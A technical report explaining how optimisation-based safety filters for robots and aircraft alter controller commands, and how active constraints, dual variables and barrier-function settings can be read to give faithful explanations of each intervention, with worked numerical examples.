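# Explaining safety-filter interventions from active constraints and dual variables

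## How a safety filter changes a proposed action

A safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the actuators, which are the motors, brakes or control surfaces that carry out the controller's commands. At every control step, the filter checks the controller's proposed action u0 against a set of safety requirements. If u0 meets them all, the filter sends it to the actuators unchanged. Otherwise, the filter computes the closest action to u0 that meets them and sends this filtered action u* instead. The difference u* − u0 is the correction, and any step with a nonzero correction counts as an intervention.

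The filter usually finds the closest safe action by solving a small optimisation problem. Along with the action, the solver's output shows which requirements restricted the choice, how much room the others left, and a number for each requirement, called its dual variable or multiplier, that measures how strongly the requirement affected the result. An engineer who stores these numbers can begin to explain every intervention.

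### Why engineers put a filter around a controller

The proposed action can come from many sources, including controllers that specialists design by hand, controllers that learn to maximise a reward, and people (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, *Data-Driven Safety Filters*). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 case with a human pilot. An F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That system overrides the pilot completely with a recovery manoeuvre, whereas a filter that works by optimisation keeps as much of the proposed action as the requirements allow.

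Safety filters are attractive for learned policies mostly because they make verification easier. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of one in a billion, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that neural networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. A filter avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers verify the filter and do not have to repeat that work when someone retrains the network.

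Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put a filter around a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In simulated tasks with obstacles in the way, the arm avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes without the filter and in 91.2% with it. Task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5% overall, but fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in one of the four groups of tasks. Some failures occurred because the model kept reaching for an object that the filter would not let the arm touch. A person watching would have seen the arm repeatedly stop short, with no indication why.

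People operating a system with a safety filter can find it hard to tell why the filter changed their input. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) ran a study with 83 participants in a car-racing simulator, and their filter altered the driver's input for 30.3% of the driving time. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction, but not whether the cause was the bend or the car in front. The filter's constraint could not have identified the cause either, because its safety measure is the smaller of two distances, one to the edge of the track and one to the nearest opponent, which combines two possible reasons into one number. Oh and colleagues warn that abrupt and opaque interventions can erode a driver's trust. A filter that keeps its requirements as separate constraints can provide more information about why it intervened.

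### The quadratic program

The usual filter of that kind solves, at every step, the problem

minimise ½(u − u0)ᵀH(u − u0) subject to Au ≤ b.

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The vector u holds the control inputs, such as velocities or accelerations. The matrix H determines how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the proposed action u0 in each direction. If H is the identity matrix, the objective is half the squared Euclidean distance from u0, so the filter picks the nearest allowed action. A designer who prefers a car to brake rather than swerve gives steering a larger weight. Each row of Au ≤ b is a linear inequality a·u ≤ b that represents one requirement.

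In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) study this program for any number of rows. In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, Rahmadiansah (2026) uses it to steer a small four-rotor aircraft past obstacles, and notes that the program has exactly one solution whenever at least one action satisfies all the rows. This requires H to be positive definite, which means that the program penalizes every departure from the proposed action. The same state and proposed action then always lead to the same filtered action.

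Some rows are limits on the actuators. Most of the interesting ones come from a barrier function h, a function of the system's state that is non-negative exactly where the state counts as safe. A simple example is the distance to a wall. Each of these rows limits how fast h may decrease, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. Requiring only that h be non-negative now would not be enough because, as Hobbs and colleagues remark, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit it. Wabersich and colleagues describe the effect of the tightening limit as "braking".

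In symbols, the requirement is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive rate that the designer chooses. If α is 1 per second, a robot one metre from a wall may approach it at no more than 1 metre per second, and a robot half a metre away at no more than 0.5 metres per second. These filters usually assume models in which the control input u enters the equations of motion linearly. The requirement is then linear in u and enters the program as a row. In Rahmadiansah, the control input is acceleration, which affects position only through velocity, so the constraint requires differentiating the barrier function twice, but each obstacle still yields one row.

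A one-step filter chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one at the current step. An ideal filter would keep the total correction small over the whole run, which would require knowing every future proposed action. Wabersich and colleagues computed an approximation of such a filter for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. It overrode the proposed input for about the first two seconds and then let everything through, although the proposed input kept pushing hard towards the limits for another four seconds. Filters that don't know future proposals have to react to each bad one as it arrives. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a worse outcome, in which a robot repeatedly makes the smallest correction and stays safely at the edge of an obstacle without ever finding a way round. Filters that plan ahead reduce this problem but need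 more computation. For a one-step filter, the solver's output can explain only the correction at that step.

### A robot near a wall and a person

A small example makes the numbers concrete. A robot moves on a flat floor, and its controller proposes the velocity (2, 1), in metres per second: 2 forwards and 1 sideways. H is the identity. The filter has three rows:

| Row | Requirement | Left side at (2, 1) | Left side at (1, 0.5) | Slack | Multiplier |
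|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | u_x ≤ 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| person | u_x + u_y ≤ 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| side speed | u_y ≤ 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The proposed action violates the wall row and the person row. If the filter enforced only the wall row, the nearest velocity would be (1, 1), whose components add up to 2, which is over the person row's limit. If it enforced only the person row, the nearest velocity would be (1.25, 0.25), which is too fast toward the wall. The answer must therefore lie on both limits, which gives u_x = 1 and u_y = 0.5. The filtered action is (1, 0.5), the correction is (−1, −0.5), and the result is well within the side-speed limit.

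With two rows there are only four cases to try: no correction, one row alone, the other alone, or both. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) uses this enumeration to build a working filter for robots that can move in any direction, without a general solver. The method does not scale, because the number of cases doubles with each added row. Wilkinson and colleagues place 679 sample points on the arm and the object in its grip and write two rows for each, for a total of 1,358. Their solver handles the program in under two milliseconds. Nobody could find the rows that mattered by reading through a list that long, but the slacks and multipliers identify them automatically.

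### The four optimality conditions

The multipliers come from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test of whether a candidate solution is the best one. Write λ for the list of multipliers, one per row. The conditions are:

1. Au* ≤ b. The action is allowed.
2. λ ≥ 0. No multiplier is negative.
3. H(u* − u0) + Aᵀλ = 0. The forces balance.
4. λ(b − a·u*) = 0 for every row. A row with room to spare has multiplier zero.

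The forces are part of a mechanical analogy. The course notes *Local Optimality Conditions* describe a ball that rolls towards the bottom of a valley until it meets a fence. In a safety filter, the bottom of the valley is the proposed action and the fences are the rows. The ball stops where the pull of the slope and the push of the fences cancel out (the third condition). A fence can push in only one direction (the second condition), and it cannot push at all unless the ball touches it (the fourth condition).

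For the robot, the third condition reads (−1, −0.5) + λ_wall(1, 0) + λ_person(1, 1) = (0, 0). The sideways part involves only the person row and gives λ_person = 0.5. The forward part then gives λ_wall = 0.5. Side speed has room to spare, so its multiplier is zero. Mestres and colleagues give the general formula, which holds when the rows that bind point in linearly independent directions. With A and b cut down to those rows,

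λ = (AH⁻¹Aᵀ)⁻¹(Au0 − b), and u* = u0 − H⁻¹Aᵀλ.

The second half writes the correction as a sum of pushes, one for each binding row.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a barrier-function program with at least one allowed action. Anyone with u0, H, A, b, u* and λ can therefore also use the conditions to check by arithmetic that u* is correct, without trusting the solver that produced it.

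The slack of a row is the room left in it at the filtered action, b − a·u*. Many control papers use "slack variable" for nearly the opposite, the amount by which a program may violate a row in exchange for a penalty. This report calls that amount the relaxation. A row is active, or binding, when its slack is zero. Rahmadiansah instead calls any obstacle within a set distance of the aircraft "active", though the row it contributes may have plenty of slack.

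The multiplier of a row is the rate at which the filter's minimum objective value falls as the row is loosened, when that rate is well defined. In the example, this value is ½(1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Moving the person limit from 1.5 to 1.51 changes the filtered action to (1, 0.51) and lowers the value to about 0.620. Dividing the drop of 0.005 by the loosening of 0.01 gives a rate of 0.5.

### When an explanation is faithful

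An explanation is faithful when it names what determined the filtered action. Suppose a bystander asks why the robot halved its sideways speed. "It would have approached the person too fast" fits the numbers, because the person row is the only binding row that involves sideways motion. "It was close to its side-speed limit" sounds sensible but is false, because that row had slack 1.5 and multiplier zero.

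Simpler methods than reading the multipliers, such as listing the requirements that the proposed action broke, can fail this test. If the controller proposes (3, 0) instead of (2, 1), the action again breaks both the wall row and the person row. But if the filter treats both as binding, the person row gets a multiplier of −0.5, which the second condition forbids. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* takes a negative multiplier as a sign that the row is not active, and uses the other row alone. The filtered action is then (1, 0), which leaves the person row with slack 0.5. Slowing down for the wall is enough to satisfy the person row, so a report that listed both rows as causes would be wrong about the person row.

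Listing every row with zero slack is also an unreliable way to explain a correction. If the controller had proposed (1, 0.5), the wall and person rows would both have had zero slack, but the filter would not have changed the action and both multipliers would have been zero.

The program takes u0 as given, so these numbers can help explain why the action changed, but not why a learned policy proposed driving toward a wall and a person.

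The candidate explanation for the robot is that the wall and the person limited its motion, with a multiplier of 0.5 each, and that the side-speed limit had no effect. The arithmetic is right, but it is still an open question whether this explanation gives a true reason for the change and whether someone other than the filter's designer could check it.

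## What the multipliers say about the change

Solving the third optimality condition for the correction gives

u* − u0 = −H⁻¹Aᵀλ.

Each row contributes −λH⁻¹a to this sum, and this contribution can be nonzero only if the row is binding. *Parameter Identification for Multirobot Systems Using Optimization Based Controllers (Extended Version)* (2020) applies the same identity to robots that avoid one another. Removing all the non-binding rows does not change the filtered action, and the remaining rows show which other robots are affecting a robot's motion.

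For the robot near a wall and a person, the wall row's push is −0.5 × (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0), and the person row's push is −0.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, −0.5). They add up to the correction, (−1, −0.5). Although the two multipliers are equal, the person row's push is longer, about 0.71 against 0.5, and it accounts for all of the sideways slowing.

### Filters with one or two rows

If only one row binds, its multiplier has a simple formula:

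λ = (a·u0 − b) / (aᵀH⁻¹a).

The numerator is the overshoot, or how far the proposed action violates the row. The denominator is how much overshoot one unit of multiplier removes. With only the person row in force, the robot's overshoot is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the denominator is 2, so the multiplier is 0.75. The push is (−0.75, −0.75), and the filtered action is (1.25, 0.25). In Rahmadiansah's quadrotor filter, the vector a lies along the line between the obstacle's centre and the aircraft, so with equal weights the push points directly away from the obstacle.

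The formula fails if a is zero, which happens in states where the control input has no immediate effect on the barrier function. A constraint row with a equal to zero can have zero slack, but it cannot change the control input. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) treats this as a separate case.

With two binding rows, write r₁ and r₂ for their overshoots and gᵢⱼ for aᵢᵀH⁻¹aⱼ. Then

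λ₁ = (g₂₂r₁ − g₁₂r₂) / (g₁₁g₂₂ − g₁₂²),

and swapping the subscripts gives λ₂. For the wall and person rows, r₁ = 1, r₂ = 1.5, g₁₁ = 1, g₁₂ = 1 and g₂₂ = 2, so both multipliers come out at 0.5. A filter needs this formula only when neither row alone is enough. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* uses it on a small quadrotor, with one row for mapped obstacles and another for unexplored space. When the nearest obstacle and the edge of the map lie in the same direction, the denominator is zero and the formula breaks down. In that situation, several sets of multipliers may fit the same action.

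The term g₁₂ measures how the two rows interact. It is positive for the wall and the person, so the push from each row also helps satisfy the other. Alone, the wall row would have a multiplier of 1 and the person row 0.75, but together each has a multiplier of only 0.5. A row's multiplier therefore depends on which other rows bind.

The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the robot is already moving sideways at 1 metre per second, its motors can reduce that speed by at most 0.1 per step, and the controller proposes (1, 1). This action breaks only the person row. Enforcing that row alone would give (0.75, 0.75), but the motors can't reduce the sideways speed that much in one step. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) solves problems like this one, with one safety row and a range for each input,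 by fixing any input that reaches its limit and spreading the remaining correction over the others. Here the method fixes the sideways speed at 0.9 and lowers the forward speed to 0.6. The person row's multiplier rises from 0.25 to 0.4, giving a push of (−0.4, −0.4), while the motor limit has a multiplier of 0.3 and pushes back with (0, 0.3).

The proposed action met the motor limit, so a list of the requirements it broke would omit that limit. But that limit is why the robot lost 0.4 of forward speed instead of 0.25. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, gives a test for when a filter can safely use only the broken requirements. The resulting action must satisfy every requirement, and no multiplier may be negative.

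Goel also notes that a correction never needs more linearly independent rows than there are control inputs. With two inputs and 20 rows, this leaves 211 combinations to search instead of more than a million. It also limits the length of an explanation, because two pushes can always account for a correction to a two-dimensional velocity.

Filters that handle the rows one after another can return a different action. If an upstream limiter first cuts the original proposal (2, 1) to the wall limit, the filter receives (1, 1), and the person row then moves it to (0.75, 0.75). That action is safe, but it is further from (2, 1) than (1, 0.5). Autenrieb and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it changes both the objective and how the correction is distributed among the actuators. The shortcut also changes the explanation, because the wall now accounts for 1 metre per second of lost forward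 speed and the person for only 0.25.

### The multiplier as a price

Economists often call a multiplier a shadow price, as Bariya notes in *Duality in Optimization* (2026). In a safety filter, it is the rate at which the correction penalty, V = ½(u* − u0)ᵀH(u* − u0), increases as the constraint is tightened.

To derive the price, change the limits b by a small amount db and assume that the same rows stay binding. The filtered action moves by some amount du, and the cost changes by

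dV = (u* − u0)ᵀH du = −λᵀA du = −λᵀdb.

The first step differentiates the cost, and the second substitutes the third optimality condition. The last step holds because a binding row stays exactly at its limit, so a·du equals the change in b. Rows with slack drop out because their multipliers are zero. The result is ∂V/∂b = −λ for each row. Nocedal's *Numerical Optimization* gives a similar argument for a wider class of problems, under the same assumption about which rows bind.

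For the robot, loosening the wall limit by δ changes the cost from 0.625 to 0.625 − 0.5δ + δ², and loosening the person limit by δ changes it to 0.625 − 0.5δ + 0.5δ². Both expressions have slope −0.5 at δ = 0, as predicted from the multipliers.

The squared terms differ, so the two multipliers fall at different rates as the limits are loosened. The wall's multiplier reaches zero once its limit has risen by 0.25, and loosening it further has no effect. The person's multiplier reaches zero only after a rise of 0.5. A multiplier is therefore not a reliable way to predict the effect of a large change in a limit.

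A multiplier measures how much a constraint interferes with the controller's request, not how dangerous the situation is. A constraint that protects a person can therefore have a small multiplier because the requested action was nearly safe.

### How the filtered action responds

An operator is more likely to ask what the robot would have done under a looser limit than how large the correction would have been. The multipliers do not directly give that action. Loosening the wall limit by δ changes the action to (1 + δ, 0.5 − δ), and loosening the person limit by δ changes it to (1, 0.5 + δ), as long as both constraints still bind.

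The wall limit affects the robot's sideways speed even though the wall row's push has no sideways part. A looser wall limit would make the robot move more slowly sideways. The person row limits the sum of its forward and sideways speeds, so any extra forward speed that the wall row allows has to come out of the sideways speed.

The general formula for these responses is

∂u*/∂b = H⁻¹Aᵀ(AH⁻¹Aᵀ)⁻¹,

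with A cut down to the binding rows. Each column shows how the action moves when one limit loosens. The formula needs the same inputs as the multipliers, so a filter that stores them can report both.

The formula stays valid until the set of binding rows changes. Mestres and colleagues divide the possible states of a system into regions, each with its own set of binding rows. Within a region, the filtered action varies smoothly with the state if the controller and the barrier functions do too. If the system, the controller and the barrier functions are linear apart from constant terms, so is the filtered action within each region. In practice, a system can stay in one region for a long time. In a simulation of an aircraft with limits on its roll and yaw rates, the filter had to search for a new set of binding rows at only 8 of 3,000 steps, so explanations of neighbouring steps would mostly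 have included the same rows.

### Units and conventions

The size of a multiplier depends on how the engineer scaled the row. In centimetres per second, the person row becomes 100u_x + 100u_y ≤ 150. The allowed actions and the filtered action stay the same, but the multiplier falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The push is still −0.005 × (100, 100) = (−0.5, −0.5). An engineer who ranked the rows by multiplier would now conclude that the wall mattered a hundred times as much as the person.

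Scaling each row removes this dependence. Divide both sides of the row by √(aᵀH⁻¹a), and its multiplier grows by the same factor, to λ√(aᵀH⁻¹a). The squared length of the row's push, measured with the weights in H, is

(λH⁻¹a)ᵀH(λH⁻¹a) = λ²aᵀH⁻¹a,

so the new multiplier equals the length of the push. For the robot the scaled multipliers are 0.5 for the wall and 0.71 for the person, whatever units the original rows used. They are still prices, with each limit now expressed as a distance in the space of actions. Nocedal recommends nearly the same quantity, the multiplier times the length of the constraint's gradient, as a measure of how sensitive the optimum is to a constraint.

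The multipliers also depend on the scale of the objective. Multiplying it by 10 multiplies every multiplier by 10 and doesn't change the action. Some papers omit the factor ½ in front of the objective, which often causes confusion. *Design and Experimental Validation of Closed-Form CBF-Based Safe Control for Stewart Platform* (2025), which describes a filter for a platform on six adjustable legs, has a factor of 2 in its multipliers for this reason. Without the ½, both of the robot's multipliers would be 1. Signs also vary. Bariya uses multipliers that are zero or negative, and papers that write rows as a·u ≥ b add the pushes instead of subtracting them. The pushes are the same under all these conventions, so they are safer to compare across filters than raw multipliers.

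### The weights are part of the explanation

Pushes depend on H, the matrix the designer uses to set the penalty for a change in each direction. Autenrieb and colleagues show that when H is diagonal, a safety row moves each input by its coefficient in the row times the row's multiplier, divided by the input's weight, so heavily weighted inputs move less. This holds until the input reaches a limit.

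The table shows what happens to the robot when the designer raises the weight on sideways changes and keeps the weight on forward changes at 1.

| Sideways weight | Filtered action | Wall row's push | Person row's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 1.5 | (1, 0.5) | (−0.25, 0) | (−0.75, −0.5) |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.7) | (0, 0) | (−1.2, −0.3) |

At a weight of 4, the filter preserves sideways speed by reducing forward speed more. The robot approaches the wall at 0.8 metres per second, which leaves the wall row with slack 0.2, so the person row accounts for the whole correction. The proposed action and the safety requirements are unchanged.

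At a weight of 1.5, the filtered action does not change, because both rows still bind and only one velocity lies on both limits. But the wall's push halves and the person's grows. How much each row contributes therefore depends partly on the designer's preferences, and any statement of those contributions should include the weights.

### Pushes that cancel

A different robot has driven into a corner where two walls meet in front of it. The first component of its velocity is motion to the right, and the second is motion ahead. Its controller outputs (0, 2), which is straight ahead. The rows are u_x + u_y ≤ 0 for the right wall and −u_x + u_y ≤ 0 for the left wall. The filtered action is (0, 0), and both multipliers are 1. The right wall's push is (−1, −1) and the left wall's is (1, −1), so the sideways parts cancel and the sum is (0, −2).

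Each wall on its own would have let the robot slide past. With only the right wall in force, for example, the filtered action would have been (−1, 1). But a display that showed only the correction would make it look as if something straight ahead had stopped the robot.

If the controller keeps proposing the same velocity, the robot stays in the corner indefinitely. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) describes this problem more generally. Filters can create spurious equilibria, where a system comes to rest in a state its main controller was not aiming for. Having several constraints makes the analysis harder because many different sets of rows can bind. An operator could at least see from the individual pushes that the robot is stuck between two walls.

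When pushes partly cancel, each can be much larger than the correction they add up to. With a narrower corner, given by the rows u_x + 0.1u_y ≤ 0 and −u_x + 0.1u_y ≤ 0, the filtered action is still (0, 0), but the multipliers rise to 10 and the pushes become (−10, −1) and (10, −1). Each push is now about five times as long as the correction.

### Why percentages are unsafe

It is tempting to condense all this into a sentence such as "the person caused 60% of the change". For the robot near the wall and the person, several reasonable calculations give different percentages:

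| Basis for the share | Wall | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, both rows in metres | 50% | 50% |
| Multipliers, person row in centimetres | 99% | 1% |
| Length of each push | 41% | 59% |
| Part of each push along the correction | 40% | 60% |
| Sideways part of each push | 0% | 100% |

Of these figures for the person's share, 60% is the best justified. Multiplying each row's multiplier by its overshoot gives 0.5 for the wall and 0.75 for the person, which add up to exactly twice the objective value of the correction. The split doesn't depend on the units of the rows, but it does depend on H. Raising the sideways weight to 1.5 increases the person's share from 60% to 82%, even though the robot moves exactly as before.

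The same calculation also works poorly when pushes oppose each other. In the example with the motor limit, the person row gets 118% of the correction and the motor limit gets −18%. The arithmetic is correct, but few operators would know how to interpret these shares. Other candidate shares come from removing rows and solving again, or from averaging over the orders of removal, as Shapley shares do.

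Percentages are easier to justify when the binding rows do not interact, so that g₁₂ is zero. Goel shows that if all the rows are at right angles to one another, correcting for one leaves the others' overshoots unchanged. Suppose the robot had a sideways limit of 0.5 in place of the person row. The filtered action would again be (1, 0.5), but the wall's push would be (−1, 0) and the sideways limit's would be (0, −0.5). The cost then splits into 0.5 and 0.125, so it is fair to say that the wall accounted for 80% of the cost. The percentage should still be labelled as a share of the cost, because the wall accounts for only 67% of the combined length of the pushes.

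When rows do interact, an explanation can give each row's push in each direction. For the original robot, the explanation could be that the wall and person limits each reduced the forward speed by 0.5 metres per second under the filter's weights, and that the person limit also reduced the sideways speed by 0.5. It could also include the effect of raising the person limit by 0.1, which would have let the robot move 0.1 faster sideways but no faster forwards. An engineer can check the reductions from the stored multipliers and the effect of raising the limit by solving the program again.

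## From a binding row to a physical reason

The wall row in the running example, u_x ≤ 1, can come from a barrier function. Suppose the wall is 3 metres away and the robot must stay at least 1 metre from it, so the barrier value h is 2 metres. With a rate setting α of 0.5 per second, the robot may approach the wall at no more than 0.5 × 2 = 1 metre per second. The controller proposes 2 metres per second, so the row binds and the filter slows the robot.

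The wall row pushed because the robot would have approached faster than the rule allows at that distance. Reporting that "the robot reached its safety limit" would be wrong, because the robot still had 2 metres to spare. The reason for the push depends on α, the model of the robot's motion and the sensed distance. With α at 1 per second, for example, the speed limit would have been 2 metres per second and the same proposal would have passed the wall row.

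### The rate setting

Mestres and colleagues give the general form of such a row. The barrier value changes at the rate dh/dt = p + q·u, where p is the change that would happen without any control input and q describes the effect of the input. The requirement dh/dt ≥ −αh then becomes

−q·u ≤ p + αh.

The right side is the row's limit b, so b combines a model, a measurement and a designer's choice. The term p is zero for a fixed wall and a robot that follows velocity commands. If a person is walking towards the robot at 0.6 metres per second, p is −0.6, and with the same 2 metres of room the robot may approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second.

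Engineers can convert the multiplier into the same terms. The speed limit is αh, so the wall row's multiplier of 0.5 means that the correction's objective value falls at a rate of 0.5 × 2 = 1 as α rises, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per metre as the sensed distance grows.

A larger change in α can alter which requirements appear in the explanation. Once α exceeds 0.625 per second, the wall row allows more than 1.25 metres per second, and the person row alone determines the filtered action. The explanation includes both the wall and the person when α is 0.5 but only the person when α is 1, although nothing in the room has moved.

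Rows are designed to bind before the system reaches the boundary. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a rule that applied only at the boundary would let the system approach it at full speed. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) simulates an object whose controller steers it towards a target behind a wall. The wall stands at 1 metre, the object should stay beyond 3 metres, and the rate setting is 3 per second. The paper's formulas imply that the filter takes over at 3.6 metres. With a rate setting of 1 per second, it would take over at 6 metres. After that, the row binds at every step, while h shrinks exponentially without reaching zero. A log of the run would contain a long series of binding rows, even though the object never reached the 3-metre limit.

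In another of their runs, the object starts at 2 metres, which is already too close. The row binds there too, and the filter moves the object away from the wall. A row can therefore bind both when the state is comfortably safe and when it already violates the requirement.

Designers usually choose α as a compromise between two kinds of bad behaviour. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, explains that a high setting lets a robot approach quickly and then requires hard braking, perhaps harder than its actuators can deliver. A low setting can stop a robot from moving near obstacles even when moving would be safe. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports simulations with settings from 1 to 50 per second. At 30 and above, abrupt velocity changes near the boundary made the joint commands jitter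 severely. One version of the filter prevented every collision at settings up to 30 but allowed some at 35 and above. An explanation that gives only the minimum distance omits a setting that strongly affected the robot's behaviour.

### Distance, slack and time

People may use the word "margin" for any of several quantities. For the robot and the wall, with α at 0.5 per second, they are:

| Margin | Value | Claim it supports |
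|---|---|---|
| Physical distance | 3 m | The robot was 3 metres from the wall. |
| Barrier value h | 2 m | It had 2 metres left before the minimum distance. |
| Slack of the wall row | 0 m/s | The rule did not allow a faster approach at that moment. |
| Time to violation, proposed speed | 1 s | At the proposed speed, it would have reached the minimum distance in 1 second. |
| Time to violation, filtered speed | 2 s | At the filtered speed, it would have taken 2 seconds. |

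*When are safety filters safe?* (2025) also defines the slack of the barrier constraint separately from the barrier value. A situation with a lower barrier value can have more slack. A robot 5 centimetres outside the minimum distance but backing away at 1 metre per second has a slack of about 1.03 metres per second, while the robot with 2 metres of room has zero slack. An operator who read slack as distance would wrongly conclude that the second robot was closer to the minimum distance.

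For a fixed wall, the filter requires a time to violation of at least 1/α. When the wall's row binds, the robot's approach speed is αh, so the time to violation at that speed is h/(αh) = 1/α, whatever the distance. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot must always be at least 2 seconds from the minimum distance at its current speed. "The proposed speed would have left 1 second, and the filter requires 2" is a more informative explanation than "too close to the wall", and a reader can check it from the distance and the speed.

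### Rows that depend on speed

Many robots control acceleration, which does not affect a distance immediately. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, give a general method for such cases. A common version, which Moon and colleagues use, has two rate settings, γ₁ and γ₂. For a robot approaching a fixed wall at speed v, it limits the acceleration towards the wall to

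γ₁γ₂h − (γ₁ + γ₂)v.

With the settings at 4.5 and 0.5 per second and h at 2 metres, the acceleration limit is 4.5 − 5v, where v is the robot's speed towards the wall. A robot at rest may accelerate towards the wall at up to 4.5 metres per second squared. At 0.5 metres per second the limit falls to 2, and at 1 metre per second the robot must brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or more. The distance is the same in all three cases, so distance alone cannot explain the different limits.

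Moon and colleagues interpret the resulting guarantee as a safe distance that grows with speed. In this example, that distance is 1 + v/4.5 metres, or about 1.22 metres at a speed of 1 metre per second. The robot is still 3 metres from the wall when the filter makes it brake, so a binding row does not mean that the robot has reached even this speed-dependent boundary. A true explanation would be that the rule required the robot to begin braking at this speed and distance.

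### Several barriers in one row

Some filters merge many barriers into one, which gives the quadratic program a single safety row. The usual tool is the soft minimum, which *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) defines for barrier values h₁ to h_N as

−(1/ρ) log(e^(−ρh₁) + … + e^(−ρh_N)).

The sharpness ρ controls how closely the result follows the true minimum. The result underestimates that minimum by at most log N / ρ. To correct a robot's velocity, *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) merges obstacle barriers in a similar way.

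The merged row has only one multiplier, so the solver's output no longer separates the obstacles. The closest substitute is a set of blending weights. The merged row's direction is a weighted average of the individual rows' directions, with weights proportional to e^(−ρh). For margins h of 0.2 and 0.3 metres and a sharpness ρ of 10 per metre, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The weights depend only on how close each obstacle is, not on what the controller proposes, so they are not shares of responsibility.

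Suppose the robot has 0.2 metres of room before a wall ahead and 0.3 metres before a wall to the side, with α at 1 per second. The controller proposes (0, 1), straight towards the side wall. With separate rows, the multipliers are 0 for the wall ahead and 0.7 for the side wall. If the controller instead proposes (1, 0), the multipliers are 0.8 and 0. The blending weights are 0.73 and 0.27 in both cases, so an explanation based on them would attribute the first intervention mostly to the wall ahead, which the robot was not approaching.

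Merging also changes the action. For the proposal (0, 1), separate rows give (0, 0.3), while the merged row gives about (−0.12, 0.96). The merged filter lets the robot approach the side wall much faster because backing away from the nearer wall offsets this in the weighted sum. As the robot gets closer to the side wall, the weights shift and the filter slows it. To explain this behaviour, an engineer would need each barrier's margin and how fast the proposal would have reduced it. Here the proposal would have reduced the side wall's margin by 1 metre per second and left the other wall's margin unchanged.

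The merged value can also be misleading as a margin. A laser scanner might represent a flat wall as 50 points, each 0.3 metres beyond the minimum distance. With a sharpness of 10, the soft minimum is 0.3 − log(50)/10, or about −0.09 metres. The filter would record a violation even though every point was acceptable. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) illustrates a similar error at low sharpness. Raising the sharpness reduces the error, but *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) notes that it also makes the merged function change direction very rapidly where one obstacle replaces another as the nearest.

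Taking the exact minimum avoids the approximation but can still give a poor explanation. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (Kamaldar, 2026) analyses a corner where two barriers are both zero. Its evaluation method picks whichever comes first in the code, so the order of a list would decide which wall the explanation names. Enforcing only that wall's barrier also lets the robot drive through the other wall. Kamaldar therefore gives a separate row to every barrier close to the minimum, which restores safety at the corner and gives each nearby obstacle its own multiplier again.

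### Learned barriers without names

Everything so far has assumed that a row comes with a meaning, such as a distance to a wall. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. Because a spill would be very hard to write as a formula in joint angles, the filter relies on a classifier trained on camera images labelled safe or failed. The classifier works on a latent state, a list of numbers into which a neural network compresses the scene. A world model, a network that predicts how the latent state will change, lets the filter estimate whether the robot can still avoid failure. If not, the filter switches to a backup policy. The filter doesn't solve a quadratic program, so it has no multipliers to read, only a safety score that fell below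 a threshold.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the switch with an optimisation that stays close to the proposed action. On a real arm, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 38% to 80%. They found that when a margin is learned from safe and failed labels, its sign is meaningful but its size is not very informative, because the value jumps near the edge of the failure set. They therefore trained the margin to vary more smoothly. Even so, a margin of 0.4 has no physical unit, and an operator could not convert it to a distance or a time. The symbol α can also mislead, because in their filter a value near 1 makes the intervention start early, whereas in the robot example a higher value makes it start later.

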